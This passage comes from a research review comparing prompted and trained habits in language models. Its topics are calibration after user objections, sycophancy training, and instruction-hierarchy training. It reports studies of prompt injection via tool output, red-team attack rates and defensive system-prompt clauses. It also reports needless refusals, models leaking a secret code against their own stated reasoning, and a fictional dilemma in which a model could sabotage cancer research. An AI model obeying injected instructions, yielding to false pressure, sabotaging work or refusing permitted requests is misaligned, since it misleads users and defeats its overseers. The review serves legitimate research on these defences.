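Here c is the probe's confidence, and each group contains answers from the same turn to which the model gave similar probabilities. Pooling the turns can hide errors in the probe's confidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are correct, but 25 of 50 answers after an objection. A probe that outputs 70% for every answer has no pooled error, because 105 of the 150 are correct. Yet its confidence is 10 points too low on the first turn and 20 points too high on the second.

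MTCal's success doesn't mean the model became better at stating its confidence. The drug assistant would still write "95%" after a doctor's objection unless the company displayed the probe's number instead. The experiment never tested whether a model fine-tuned to state its confidence would keep that habit after a user objected.

The result shows that the model's internal activity contains enough information for a calibrated estimate after an objection. Some of that information is probably simple, such as the fact that answers given after an objection are less often right. In one conversation, MTCal's confidence in "Henry IV" rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model kept that answer through two objections, then dropped to 0.44 when the model switched to a wrong answer. MTCal's Brier score for Llama on trivia was 0.200, compared with 0.278 for stated confidence. Answering "50%" every time would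 score 0.25, so MTCal was only moderately informative and stated confidence was worse than that constant guess.

A probe trained on trivia did almost as well on two other question sets as probes trained on those sets. The objections all came from the same list of eight, so the test shows that the probe still works on new subjects but doesn't cover new kinds of pressure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried, as a defence, a system prompt telling the model to beware of malicious users and check what it knows. Answers stayed more accurate when the software instead inserted the model's confidence in its earlier replies into the conversation. They were more accurate still with ConfChat, which uses MTCal to rescore possible words and also counts their scores from the first turn. ConfChat therefore tends to favour the original answer. None of the eight messages contained evidence, so the experiment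 can't show how ConfChat handles a justified correction.

### A defensive prompt and fine-tuning on the same models

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, come closer to directly comparing prompting with training. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then tried to talk them into the wrong answer over four turns. After each turn they asked the question again, but kept that exchange out of the conversation. Robustness is the percentage of cases in which the model did not go from a correct answer to a wrong one by the fourth turn.

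The prompted defence was a system prompt telling the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. For the trained defence, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 400 of the cases in which it had given way, paired with responses that identified and resisted the rhetorical tactics.

| Model | No defence (%) | Prompted (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
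| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning worked better on every model. Fine-tuning barely improved the robustness of the two Llama models, while a single instruction raised it by 26 and 15 points. Small gaps in the table are unreliable, because the paper's results by question set imply prompted averages that differ from the table's by one to ten points. Fine-tuning beats prompting on GPT-4o mini and Mistral with either set of figures. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because they had practised on the kinds of appeal used in the test.

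One type of appeal just repeated the false claim, but GPT-4o wrote the others and was allowed to invent facts. For example, to persuade a model that identical twins can differ in sex, it claimed that a "National Institute of Genetics" had documented cases. A model that can't look this up has some reason to reconsider. Huang and colleagues never supplied a true correction, so a model that refused to change any answer would score 100%.

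They also tested whether asking a model for its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 5, would steady its answers. It made the answers less robust on average in 12 of the 18 pairings of a model with a question set. A fair coin would give at least 12 heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that asking for confidence generally reduces robustness. Some effects were very large. Qwen2.5 7B's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9% under the standard appeals, but Mistral 7B's robustness on medical questions rose from 4.7% to 28.1%. Qwen2.5 72B became less robust in all 21 conditions. A company that adds "give the probability that it is correct" to its system prompt should therefore test whether the line makes the assistant easier to talk out of a correct answer.

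Asking for confidence also changed how well the defences worked. The fine-tuned Mistral fell 28 points, from 79.3% to 51.2%, while the prompted one lost one point in the summary figures and about eight in the detailed ones. On GPT-4o mini, the trained defence stayed at 98.7% and the prompted one fell to 90.3%. A trained defence can therefore weaken when the required answer format changes, even if the pressure stays the same.

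The confidence scores were a poor guide to whether the model was still right. In cases where Llama 3.2 3B gave way on the second appeal, its average confidence fell from 4.06 to 3.13 after the first appeal, then rose to 4.65, higher than at the start, once it had adopted the false answer.

A model's stated confidence can change even when no user objects. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, altered the input in ways meant to preserve its meaning and found that stated confidence often dropped and many answers changed. Most of the defences they tried did not help or made things worse. They worked mainly with two old models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and prompted them for their confidence, so the results do not show whether a trained habit would be steadier.

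### Training against particular kinds of pressure

In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed a training method called Pressure-Tune. They turned multiple-choice science questions into 11,190 dialogues in which the model answers correctly and the user insists on a wrong option. A stronger model, given the correct answer, wrote reasoned replies rejecting the user's suggestion. They then fine-tuned the smaller model to produce such replies.

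On new questions from the same collection, the share of wrong suggestions that Llama 3 8B resisted rose from 0.7% to 60.3%, and Qwen3 4B's share rose from 48.3% to 95.7%. Accuracy without pressure barely changed in most models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared their method only with pinpoint tuning, another kind of training, one version of which cut Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 81.2% to 49.3%. They did not include a prompted baseline, so a sentence in the system prompt might have achieved part of the same gain, as it did for most of Huang and colleagues' models.

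In the same study, training on follow-up objections gave much weaker protection when the user's wrong suggestion was already in the question. Across the eight models, resistance to suggestions in a follow-up message rose by an average of 56 points, which removed about two thirds of the failures. Resistance to suggestions in the question rose by an average of 15 points, which removed about a quarter of the failures, and nearly half of that average gain came from a single model, Llama 3.1 8B.

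Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained in the opposite direction, on pressure in the opening message. The user claims to be anything from a student to a Nobel laureate and asserts an opinion. Each question appears in separate examples with contradictory evidence, but the user's opinion stays the same, so the evidence supports the user in half of the examples and contradicts the user in the other half. In Pressure-Tune's training data, by contrast, the user is always wrong.

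They used reinforcement learning with a reward built from separate parts, a method they call reward decomposition. On factual questions the reward is:

reward = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

R_q rewards factual correctness and R_c rewards following the evidence. R_p rewards staying close to a reference answer, which the model gave to the same question and evidence without pressure. R_pos rewards taking the opposite position when the evidence points that way, and R_g penalises hedging and agreeing with the user's opinion. The Greek letters are fixed weights. Because the reference answer changes with the evidence, the model can't earn a high reward by never changing its position.

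Mohsin and colleagues then tested five models on kinds of pressure that were absent from the training. In answer priming, the question hints at a wrong answer. After training, the models followed the hint less often, by 15.9 to 16.9 percentage points, but they still followed it in 53% to 64% of cases. The rate at which they gave in to a follow-up "Are you sure?" fell by only 0 to 4 points.

That second figure may not reflect a failure to generalise, because capitulation started between 0% and 6.2%, leaving almost nothing to remove. In Mistral 7B, capitulation fell by about two thirds, from 6.2% to 1.9%, while answer priming fell by only a fifth, from 80.3% to 64.1%. The starting rates were low because of the test itself. Llama 3.1 8B never capitulated here, but it adopted the user's answer 92% of the time in Zhang, Jia and colleagues' experiment, where the user named a wrong option. The reward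 study therefore can't show whether its training would help against that stronger kind of follow-up.

The training did not reduce the models' tendency to accept a user's questionable framing of a problem or to side with the user on moral questions. When the user appealed to years of personal effort instead of authority, the training improved the models' resistance on factual questions but not on matters of opinion. Mohsin and colleagues did not include a prompted baseline either.

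The protection from both methods extends beyond the exact training examples, but it carries over more readily to new questions than to pressure that takes another form or appears in another place. Neither study continued the conversation for tens of turns after training. OpenAI's tests with adversarial personas differ from both studies because the prompt itself contains an instruction to behave badly.

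### Whether resistance extends to justified corrections

Zhang, Jia and colleagues state that Pressure-Tune preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, but the users in their reported pressure tests only suggest wrong answers. To test this responsiveness directly, Ma, Zou and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train four models to keep correct answers under pressure, then measured both yielding to pressure and updating on valid feedback across four question sets.

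The training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less likely to accept evidence. On a fact-checking set, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 points less often but also corrected itself from a reference note 53.7 points less often. But on questions about little-known people and things, the same model yielded 41.9 points less often and corrected itself 9.6 points more often. For Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before the training, yielding rose on all four sets.

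Training on both goals together worked better, but not reliably. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.9 points on the fact-checking set instead of losing heavily, and its yielding still fell by 26.4 points. But in seven of the 16 pairings, the two abilities did not improve together. Including cases where the user is right in the training set is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee that both abilities will improve.

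Prompting has a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. The models deferred less to users, but they also became less willing to accept claims from experts, textbooks and software tools, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models). Without the prompts, models that deferred less to users also deferred less to trustworthy sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus would look much better than Sonnet in an ordinary test of capitulation, but a pharmacist with the right reference book would also find Opus much harder to correct.

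Yielding to users and updating on reliable corrections seem to depend on some of the same components inside the model. When Shapira and colleagues removed a very small set of weights that supported deference to the user in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, though their other abilities stayed largely intact. Ma, Zou and colleagues also found substantial overlap between the components behind yielding and updating.

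According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing capitulation also suppresses self-correction when a model has to answer before it can finish reasoning. With enough room to reason, capitulation and self-correction no longer change together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues limited replies to one to four words, and Huang and colleagues' checks allowed only "Yes" or "No". Both studies may therefore overstate how much an objection would harm an assistant that can write a full reply.

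But models can still give in to pressure when they have room to reason. All five models tested by Islam and colleagues wrote out their reasoning, yet four of them adopted the wrong answer in more than a fifth of cases after an objection. When the researchers gave the models back their own reasoning from before the pressure, 79.2% of the wrong answers on a set of visual mathematics problems became correct again, which suggests that the pressure had corrupted the reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports a different failure in models that reason well. Their written reasoning stayed correct through eight turns of pressure, but the final answer changed to a wrong one.

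## Tests with conflicting instructions

Unlike an objection to an answer, a request for something the system prompt forbids conflicts with the prompt itself. Developers train models specifically to handle this conflict, so researchers can test the same model before and after that training to show how much a prompt's durability depends on the model's weights.

### "One word, no caveats"

Suppose the drug assistant's system prompt tells it to give a probability after every answer. A nurse asks which of two painkillers is safer for a patient with kidney disease and adds, "One word, no caveats." The model can't fully obey both instructions, so it needs a rule for which to follow. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and the output of software tools. OpenAI reserves the system role for its own text, so the hospital's prompt counts as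 a developer message, which still outranks the nurse's message.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a shrinking set of permitted replies:

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and C_i is the set of replies that satisfy the i-th role, where the first role ranks highest. In this example, C₁ contains every reply that includes a probability, and C₂ contains every one-word reply without a caveat, which is what the nurse requested. No reply is in both sets, so the model should ignore the nurse's request.

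This rule is blunt when applied to whole messages, because the model could still be brief. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split messages into single instructions and use a language model to flag pairs that contradict each other. A solver then picks the compatible set with the highest total weight. Each instruction weighs B^(K−A), where A is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools, K is the depth of the hierarchy, and B is large enough that lower-ranking instructions can't outweigh a higher one. With B = 10 and K = 2, the hospital's line weighs 100 and each of the nurse's two requests weighs 10. The solver drops "no caveats". It keeps "one word" if the language model treats a percentage as compatible with a one-word answer, and the reply becomes "Paracetamol, 90%."

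The nurse's request has a different status if the hospital wrote no such line and the hedging comes from training alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults of style, which a user can override implicitly, from defaults such as truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can override. Neither users nor developers can override hard safety rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, with "Express uncertainty" in the weakest class and "Do not lie" in the class that needs an explicit instruction. Under those rules, a user's request for a one-word answer may legitimately switch off hedging that comes from training, but not hedging that a developer's prompt requires.

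Who wrote the prompt also matters. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if the nurse had asked for probabilities herself, her later "no caveats" would override that request. A test that counted the missing probabilities as a loss of durability would penalise correct behaviour.

The assistant may still need to treat a request for a shorter answer differently from a request to leave out a warning. If the nurse gives up a percentage, she can ask for it again. But if the drug is safe for this patient only at a reduced dose, a one-word answer without that condition is misleading, and she has no reason to ask a follow-up question. OpenAI gives incorrect medication doses as an example of an error that can cause harm, and lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the damage. Under its 2025 rules, models should also respect the implied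 intent of a higher-ranking instruction as well as its wording. A hospital that asks for probabilities presumably wants nurses to catch mistakes. The assistant could serve that purpose without explaining the 90%, as long as it kept the dose limit.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in a 2024 paper. It ranks system messages above user messages and puts tool output at the bottom. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in text from an untrusted source. The software developer Willison summarises the paper in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, explaining that a model that refuses every instruction in untrusted text also refuses harmless ones. Wallace and colleagues instead trained models to consider whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the higher-ranking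 ones.

Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. The model being trained had to work out whether a conflict existed before it could earn the reward. Guo and colleagues argue that this approach includes instructions that are hard to follow in themselves, encourages refusals and uses fixed attacks.

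Their own dataset, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is designed to avoid these problems. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction (such as "Output must be valid JSON"), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks the reply. During training, a second language model fills the slot with a message intended to make the first model break its instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the first model, reads the result and revises, up to a fixed number of attempts. The first model then answers the final message several times, and the program's scores serve as the reward. The second model's weights never change, but its messages get harder because the model it tests them on keeps improving.

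Guo and colleagues used programs to grade responses because language models make mistakes as judges. In one case, a system message required the label "positive" and a lower-ranking message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly kept the lower case, but the language-model judge marked the attack as a success.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, removing about 63% of the failures. Some of those benchmarks resemble the training tasks. On OpenAI's internal set of multi-turn conversations, which does not, the trained version (GPT-5-Mini-R) obeyed the developer over the user 95% of the time, up from 83%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The trained model should therefore follow the hospital's prompt more reliably when a nurse's instructions conflict with it, but the study gives no evidence of improvement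 when OpenAI's own instructions conflict with the hospital's.

Persistent attackers could still break the trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack both it and the original GPT-5-Mini, and let them refine their attempts. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% with GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per task on the trained version. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, the attacking model's success rate rose steadily.

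A model could score well on most of these tasks by refusing anything suspicious, which is the same defect as false abstention. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN, the user asks for a dummy PIN to use in testing, and the model fails if it refuses.

They also trained a version without these tasks. It was slightly more robust (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but it scored much lower on avoiding needless refusals (83.1% instead of 95.0%) and on helpfulness in safety-related conversations (61.3% instead of 77.3%). The benefit of including the tasks may not extend far beyond similar ones, though. Compared with the original GPT-5-Mini, the full training raised the score for avoiding needless refusals from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in the dataset, but left it almost unchanged, at 90%, on a separate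 benchmark. The full training also lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%.

### Which conflicts models still lose

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. The newest models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer their developers' latest. In one part of the benchmark, the user asks for something that the system prompt forbids. In the other, a tool returns text containing an instruction that the user never gave. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4. The averages by type of rule were:

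| What the rule protects | System prompt against user (%) | User against tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Confidential information | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| How it may use them | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | not tested |
| The user's task | not tested | 66.6 |
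| Average | 84.6 | 69.6 |

On similar scenarios without a conflict, the models succeeded 96.6% and 98.3% of the time, so the conflict accounts for most of the failures. The drug assistant would face both kinds of conflict. A nurse might ask it to drop the probabilities, and a web page it looks up might contain an instruction to report a drug as safe. When tool output included instructions to misrepresent the information it contained, models resisted only 45.4% of the time on average.

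The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance in direct conflicts with the user rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B rose from 33.1% to 70.6%, while GPT 5.4 started at 98.4% and had little room to improve. When the prompt also required the model to refuse in an exact form of words, the average fell to 85.0%, but replies that followed the original rule and got the wording of the refusal wrong were scored as failures.

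Indirect requests were slightly harder than open ones. If a system prompt bans the word "example", an open request asks the model to say it, while an indirect request asks a question that naturally leads to it. Average compliance was 85.8% for open requests and 83.1% for indirect ones, but Grok 4.20 had a larger drop, from 96.3% to 86.3%. "Just the number" is an indirect request because the nurse never mentions probabilities.

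Every conflict in the benchmark involves a single user message. McCauley and colleagues leave longer conversations to a separate study because the added length or difficulty could explain any change in score.

### Where the process breaks

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) put up to eight harmless exchanges between a system prompt and a user message that conflicted with it. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which write out their reasoning. When a reply broke the higher-ranking instruction, another model read the reasoning to find the first step that went wrong. The tested model might have overlooked an instruction, found both but ranked them wrongly, or ranked them correctly but written a reply that didn't follow that ranking. Written reasoning isn't a complete record of how a model reaches an answer, so the diagnosis is approximate.

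More exchanges generally meant more failures, especially for rules about format and wording. With no exchanges in between, Qwen failed mostly because it ranked the instructions wrongly, but as the conversation grew it increasingly overlooked the system prompt's rule. On safety rules, Qwen still mostly made ranking errors, while Claude usually reached the right decision and then failed to carry it out. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code in the reply. The untreated model in Li and Gu's abstention study similarly identified a question as unanswerable and answered it anyway.

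Training a model to rank instructions may therefore do little if the model overlooks an instruction or doesn't act on its ranking. In a separate test, a system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English and the user asked for French. Gemma followed the system prompt 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and 0.0% after eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it almost always answered correctly, so the instruction was still available to the model even when it no longer controlled the replies.

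They used this ability to build a check that needs no training. The model drafts a reply, reviews the draft against the higher-ranking instructions and rewrites it if necessary. This reduced failures on format and wording rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It also increased the median response time by 48% in a test with Gemma. Claude's check gave an unnecessary warning on 20.8% of harmless requests in the safety set.

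### Conflicts between whole goals

Most of these conflicts are about restrictions on a task. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints, which limit how to do it. "Summarise this paper" is a goal and "in three bullets" is a constraint. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, a training set from Nvidia. Such a conflict could arise if a hospital told its assistant to assess whether claims about drugs are supported, and a nurse then asked it for a leaflet arguing that a certain drug is safe.

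Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 artificial examples from pairs of text-processing instructions, each of which applies to the other. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. If T_s and T_u are the two operations, s is the system message and u is the user message, then:

preferred reply = T_s(u)

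rejected reply = T_u(s)

A program can compute both replies exactly, so nobody has to judge them. The preferred reply treats the user's message as text to work on, even though the message is phrased as an instruction. Chen and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to make the preferred replies more likely.

They tested the models on four benchmarks with more realistic conflicts, including IH-Benchmark, and measured:

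conflict resistance = performance with the conflict ÷ performance without it

The average rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Performance on tasks without conflicts rose by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by an average of 1.1 for Gemma. The models evidently learned something general about whose instruction to follow from such artificial examples.

Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite gave 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on that part alone. But the combined set had 15,850 examples, compared with 6,306 in the smaller one, so the amount of training may explain some of the gain. In a few tests, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better when somebody tried to distract it than when nobody did. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and suggest mixing in examples without conflicts. They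 did not test attacks designed for their trained models.

### How training makes a prompt last

The prompts on these benchmarks were the same before and after training, so the improvement must come from the weights. Training taught GPT-5-Mini-R nothing specific about most of the rules in the tests, yet it followed them more often than the original model did when a user asked it not to. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% in the original model to 0.7% in GPT-5-Mini-R. A prompt's durability therefore depends partly on training, which in this case gave the model a general habit of letting certain instructions prevail.

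The rest depends on the prompt. In IH-Benchmark, stronger wording brought a 15-point gain. But general advice about priorities seems to help less than a well-worded rule. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a prompt that stated the full order of priority brought only limited gains on a benchmark called IHEval. Guo and colleagues also tried adding the hierarchy to the system prompt and repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message. Several such measures helped GPT-5-Mini. On GPT-5-Mini-R they helped little and did more harm to its other abilities, and some made it less robust. The benefits of prompting and training for the same habit again did not simply add together, just as they had not in the experiments that restored a prompt after context distillation.

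A comparison between a prompted and a trained habit is therefore a comparison between two kinds of training. The trained drug assistant relies on training about probabilities, while the prompted one relies on training about whose instructions to follow. A developer who uses only a prompt still benefits from the second kind but doesn't control it. The same line in a system prompt might be fragile in Qwen 3 235B, which followed the user over the system prompt in about 40% of conflicts, and very durable in GPT 5.4, which did so in fewer than 2%.

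Hierarchy training could also weaken trained habits such as hedging. A model that follows system prompts more faithfully should be more likely to drop its default hedging when an operator tells it to sound certain. None of these studies tested this prediction.

### Whether the results extend to hedging

The tests mostly use rules about format, tasks, secrets and safety. In several of them, disclaimers are the nearest thing to hedging. One of the 19 basic task types in IH-Challenge is called "disclaimer", and IH-Benchmark has a group of 20 scenarios named "allow-disclaimer", which McCauley and colleagues class with the format rules. Checking that a disclaimer is present doesn't show whether the model has good reason to include it, so an assistant that attached "90%" to every answer would pass.

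*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's wider test of its own rules, which does cover honesty. The test's 596 everyday prompts cover all the Model Spec's policies for text, and compliance ranges from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. One prompt sets the model up as a bot that replies only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. But the prompts are spread over 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, so the test could provide little evidence about uncertainty in particular.

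There is some reason to expect the training to carry over. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to reveal answers, and a user who asks it for "just the answer". This is close to the nurse's request, and a program can't easily grade the response. GPT-5-Mini-R withheld the answer 99% of the time on such tasks, but the original model already did so 97% of the time. A better test would be to train an open model on the IH-Challenge data, which OpenAI has published, and give it the line about probabilities before and after training. The researchers would then ask it for one word without caveats, on questions with known answers, and measure whether it still gives probabilities and whether these still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

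The most relevant result so far, from IH-Benchmark, is discouraging. In one group of scenarios, the system prompt requires the model to include certain details from a record, and the user tries to get it to leave them out, as the nurse might with a dose limit. The models kept the details 68.7% of the time on average, while they followed the other three groups of rules on accuracy and completeness about 90% of the time.

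## Tests of transfer to new tasks and wordings

A developer can write an instruction and expect it to apply to tasks nobody had in mind at the time. The drug assistant's instruction about probabilities mentions no subject, so it covers a question about wound dressings as well as one about painkillers. A trained habit, by contrast, has no stated scope. If all the training examples were short questions about drugs, the model might have learned to give a probability after every answer, only after answers about drugs, or only after short answers. All three habits fit the examples equally well, so the difference shows only when a nurse asks for something else, such as a discharge letter.

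The instruction's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the model still has to recognise that the instruction applies. It may not treat a dose in a discharge letter as an "answer". An instruction also carries over the form of a habit more reliably than its substance. The model will probably put a confidence number after its answer about wound dressings, but the number is useful only if it tracks the model's accuracy on that subject. Training can improve this, sometimes on subjects far from the training examples, as when Li and Gu's training on one payphone question improved abstention in graduate-level science.

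### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence for each type of question was GPT-3's accuracy on that type. After training on addition and subtraction, the model stayed moderately calibrated on multiplication and division. A prompt containing 50 examples did almost as well as fine-tuning.

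Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting alone does not calibrate a model well, but that fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers does, even on new subjects. They measured confidence as the probability the fine-tuned model gives to "yes" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. A user would not see this number unless the software displayed it.

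The closest recent successor is Wang, Ma and Liu's work on stated distributions. Training helped on new collections of questions, but usually less than on familiar ones. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) teaches a different skill with a similar name. A user asks for one random number from, say, a Poisson distribution with a given mean, and the model is calibrated if its outputs follow that distribution over many requests. The paper shows how far training in probabilities can carry over, though this kind of calibration has nothing to do with whether the model answers factual questions correctly.

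One of their two training methods works out the correct probability of every next token:

target for token v after the text so far = probability of all valid numbers that continue with v ÷ probability of all valid numbers that begin with the text so far

If the valid numbers are 10, 12, 15 and 20, all equally likely, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be "1" with probability 75%. After a "1", the digits "0", "2" and "5" should each have a probability of one third. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these targets. The other method trains the model on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

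Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. The training also changed answers to ordinary requests, such as naming a random city. When Qwen3-14B answered each such request 100 times, the share of distinct answers rose from 10.9% to 49.1%.

They also compared training with a prompt that asks the model to write a random string and derive its number from it. The prompt helped a few models but did worse than training in all 12. On a subset of the unfamiliar distributions, Qwen3-4B produced a valid number 100% of the time with the plain request and 4.3% of the time with this prompt. A simpler prompt might have transferred better, so the poor result for this elaborate one doesn't show that prompting in general transfers poorly.

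However, the trained models lost other abilities. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 62% to about 2%. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers taught the models to answer briefly and skip their reasoning. If so, this unintended habit also transferred to new tasks. A company that trains the drug assistant only on short answers followed by a percentage runs a similar risk.

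### Rewording the prompt

Changing a prompt's wording without changing its meaning is a small test of transfer. Baldelli and colleagues reworded their request in several ways, such as by turning it into a question or adding a sentence about the weather. For each of the 12 models, the trained versions had a lower error on their worst wording than the untrained version had on its best.

The trained versions' errors also varied less across wordings in absolute terms, partly because they were so much smaller. For Qwen3-14B, the untrained model's error was 52% higher with the worst wording than with the best, while one trained version's was only 9% higher. But for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was 21% before training and more than 100% after one kind of training, because the trained model had trouble with parameters written in JSON, a data format. Training therefore doesn't always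 reduce how much a model's error varies with wording, relative to the size of the error.

Methods that read a model's internal confidence can be sensitive to wording too. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, test software that withholds a model's less confident answers. The model itself has neither a prompted nor a trained habit of abstaining. For a multiple-choice question, the software computes:

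s = −log(probability of the option the model chose)

The software shows an answer if its score, s, is at or below a threshold. An option with a probability of 80% has a score of 0.22, and one with a probability of 50% scores 0.69. The researchers set the threshold using questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they calculate an upper limit on the error rate among the answers the software would show, then choose the highest threshold for which this limit is at most 10%.

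They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt on school science questions, then changed the prompt.

| Prompt | Threshold | Errors among answers shown | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | Original | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Asks for reasoning steps | Original | 20.3% | 67.4% |
| Asks for reasoning steps | Reset for this prompt | 6.7% | 36.0% |

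The formal wording made almost no difference, but asking for reasoning raised the error rate to twice the permitted level. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the model spreading its probability more widely over the options. The wider spread explains why the software withheld more answers, but it should have made the remaining answers more likely to be correct. The model must also have become less accurate, or its scores must have become a worse guide to which answers were right.

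A change in the questions can break the guarantee even when the prompt stays the same. When hard questions made up half of the test instead of a third, Qwen3-4B exceeded the budget in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix matched. If nurses gradually began asking the drug assistant harder questions, a threshold set in its first month could fail in the same way. Resetting the threshold takes only a few hundred graded answers and no retraining.

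Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. In the dilemma, the model could sabotage a cancer research project. Later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, also gave different answers about their values depending on whether they were asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". A hospital that renames its assistant in the system prompt could therefore weaken habits that the developer trained under the original name, although nobody has tested this for hedging or abstention.

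### OpenAI's training in beneficial traits

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026) reports the broadest transfer from training. The researchers chose 15 traits and 12 subject areas, including health, law and games. A language model wrote conversations in which showing a given trait takes judgement, for example because the user is in a hurry or the facts are uncertain. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, which determined the reward.

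They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The baseline received OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. The other model received the same mix, except that trait conversations replaced 5% of it. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the scores were:

| Trait | What it requires | Baseline | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Making the strongest claim the evidence supports, without hiding doubt | 0.371 | 0.542 |
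| Metacognitive transparency | Showing assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility | Accepting correction and oversight | 0.264 | 0.468 |
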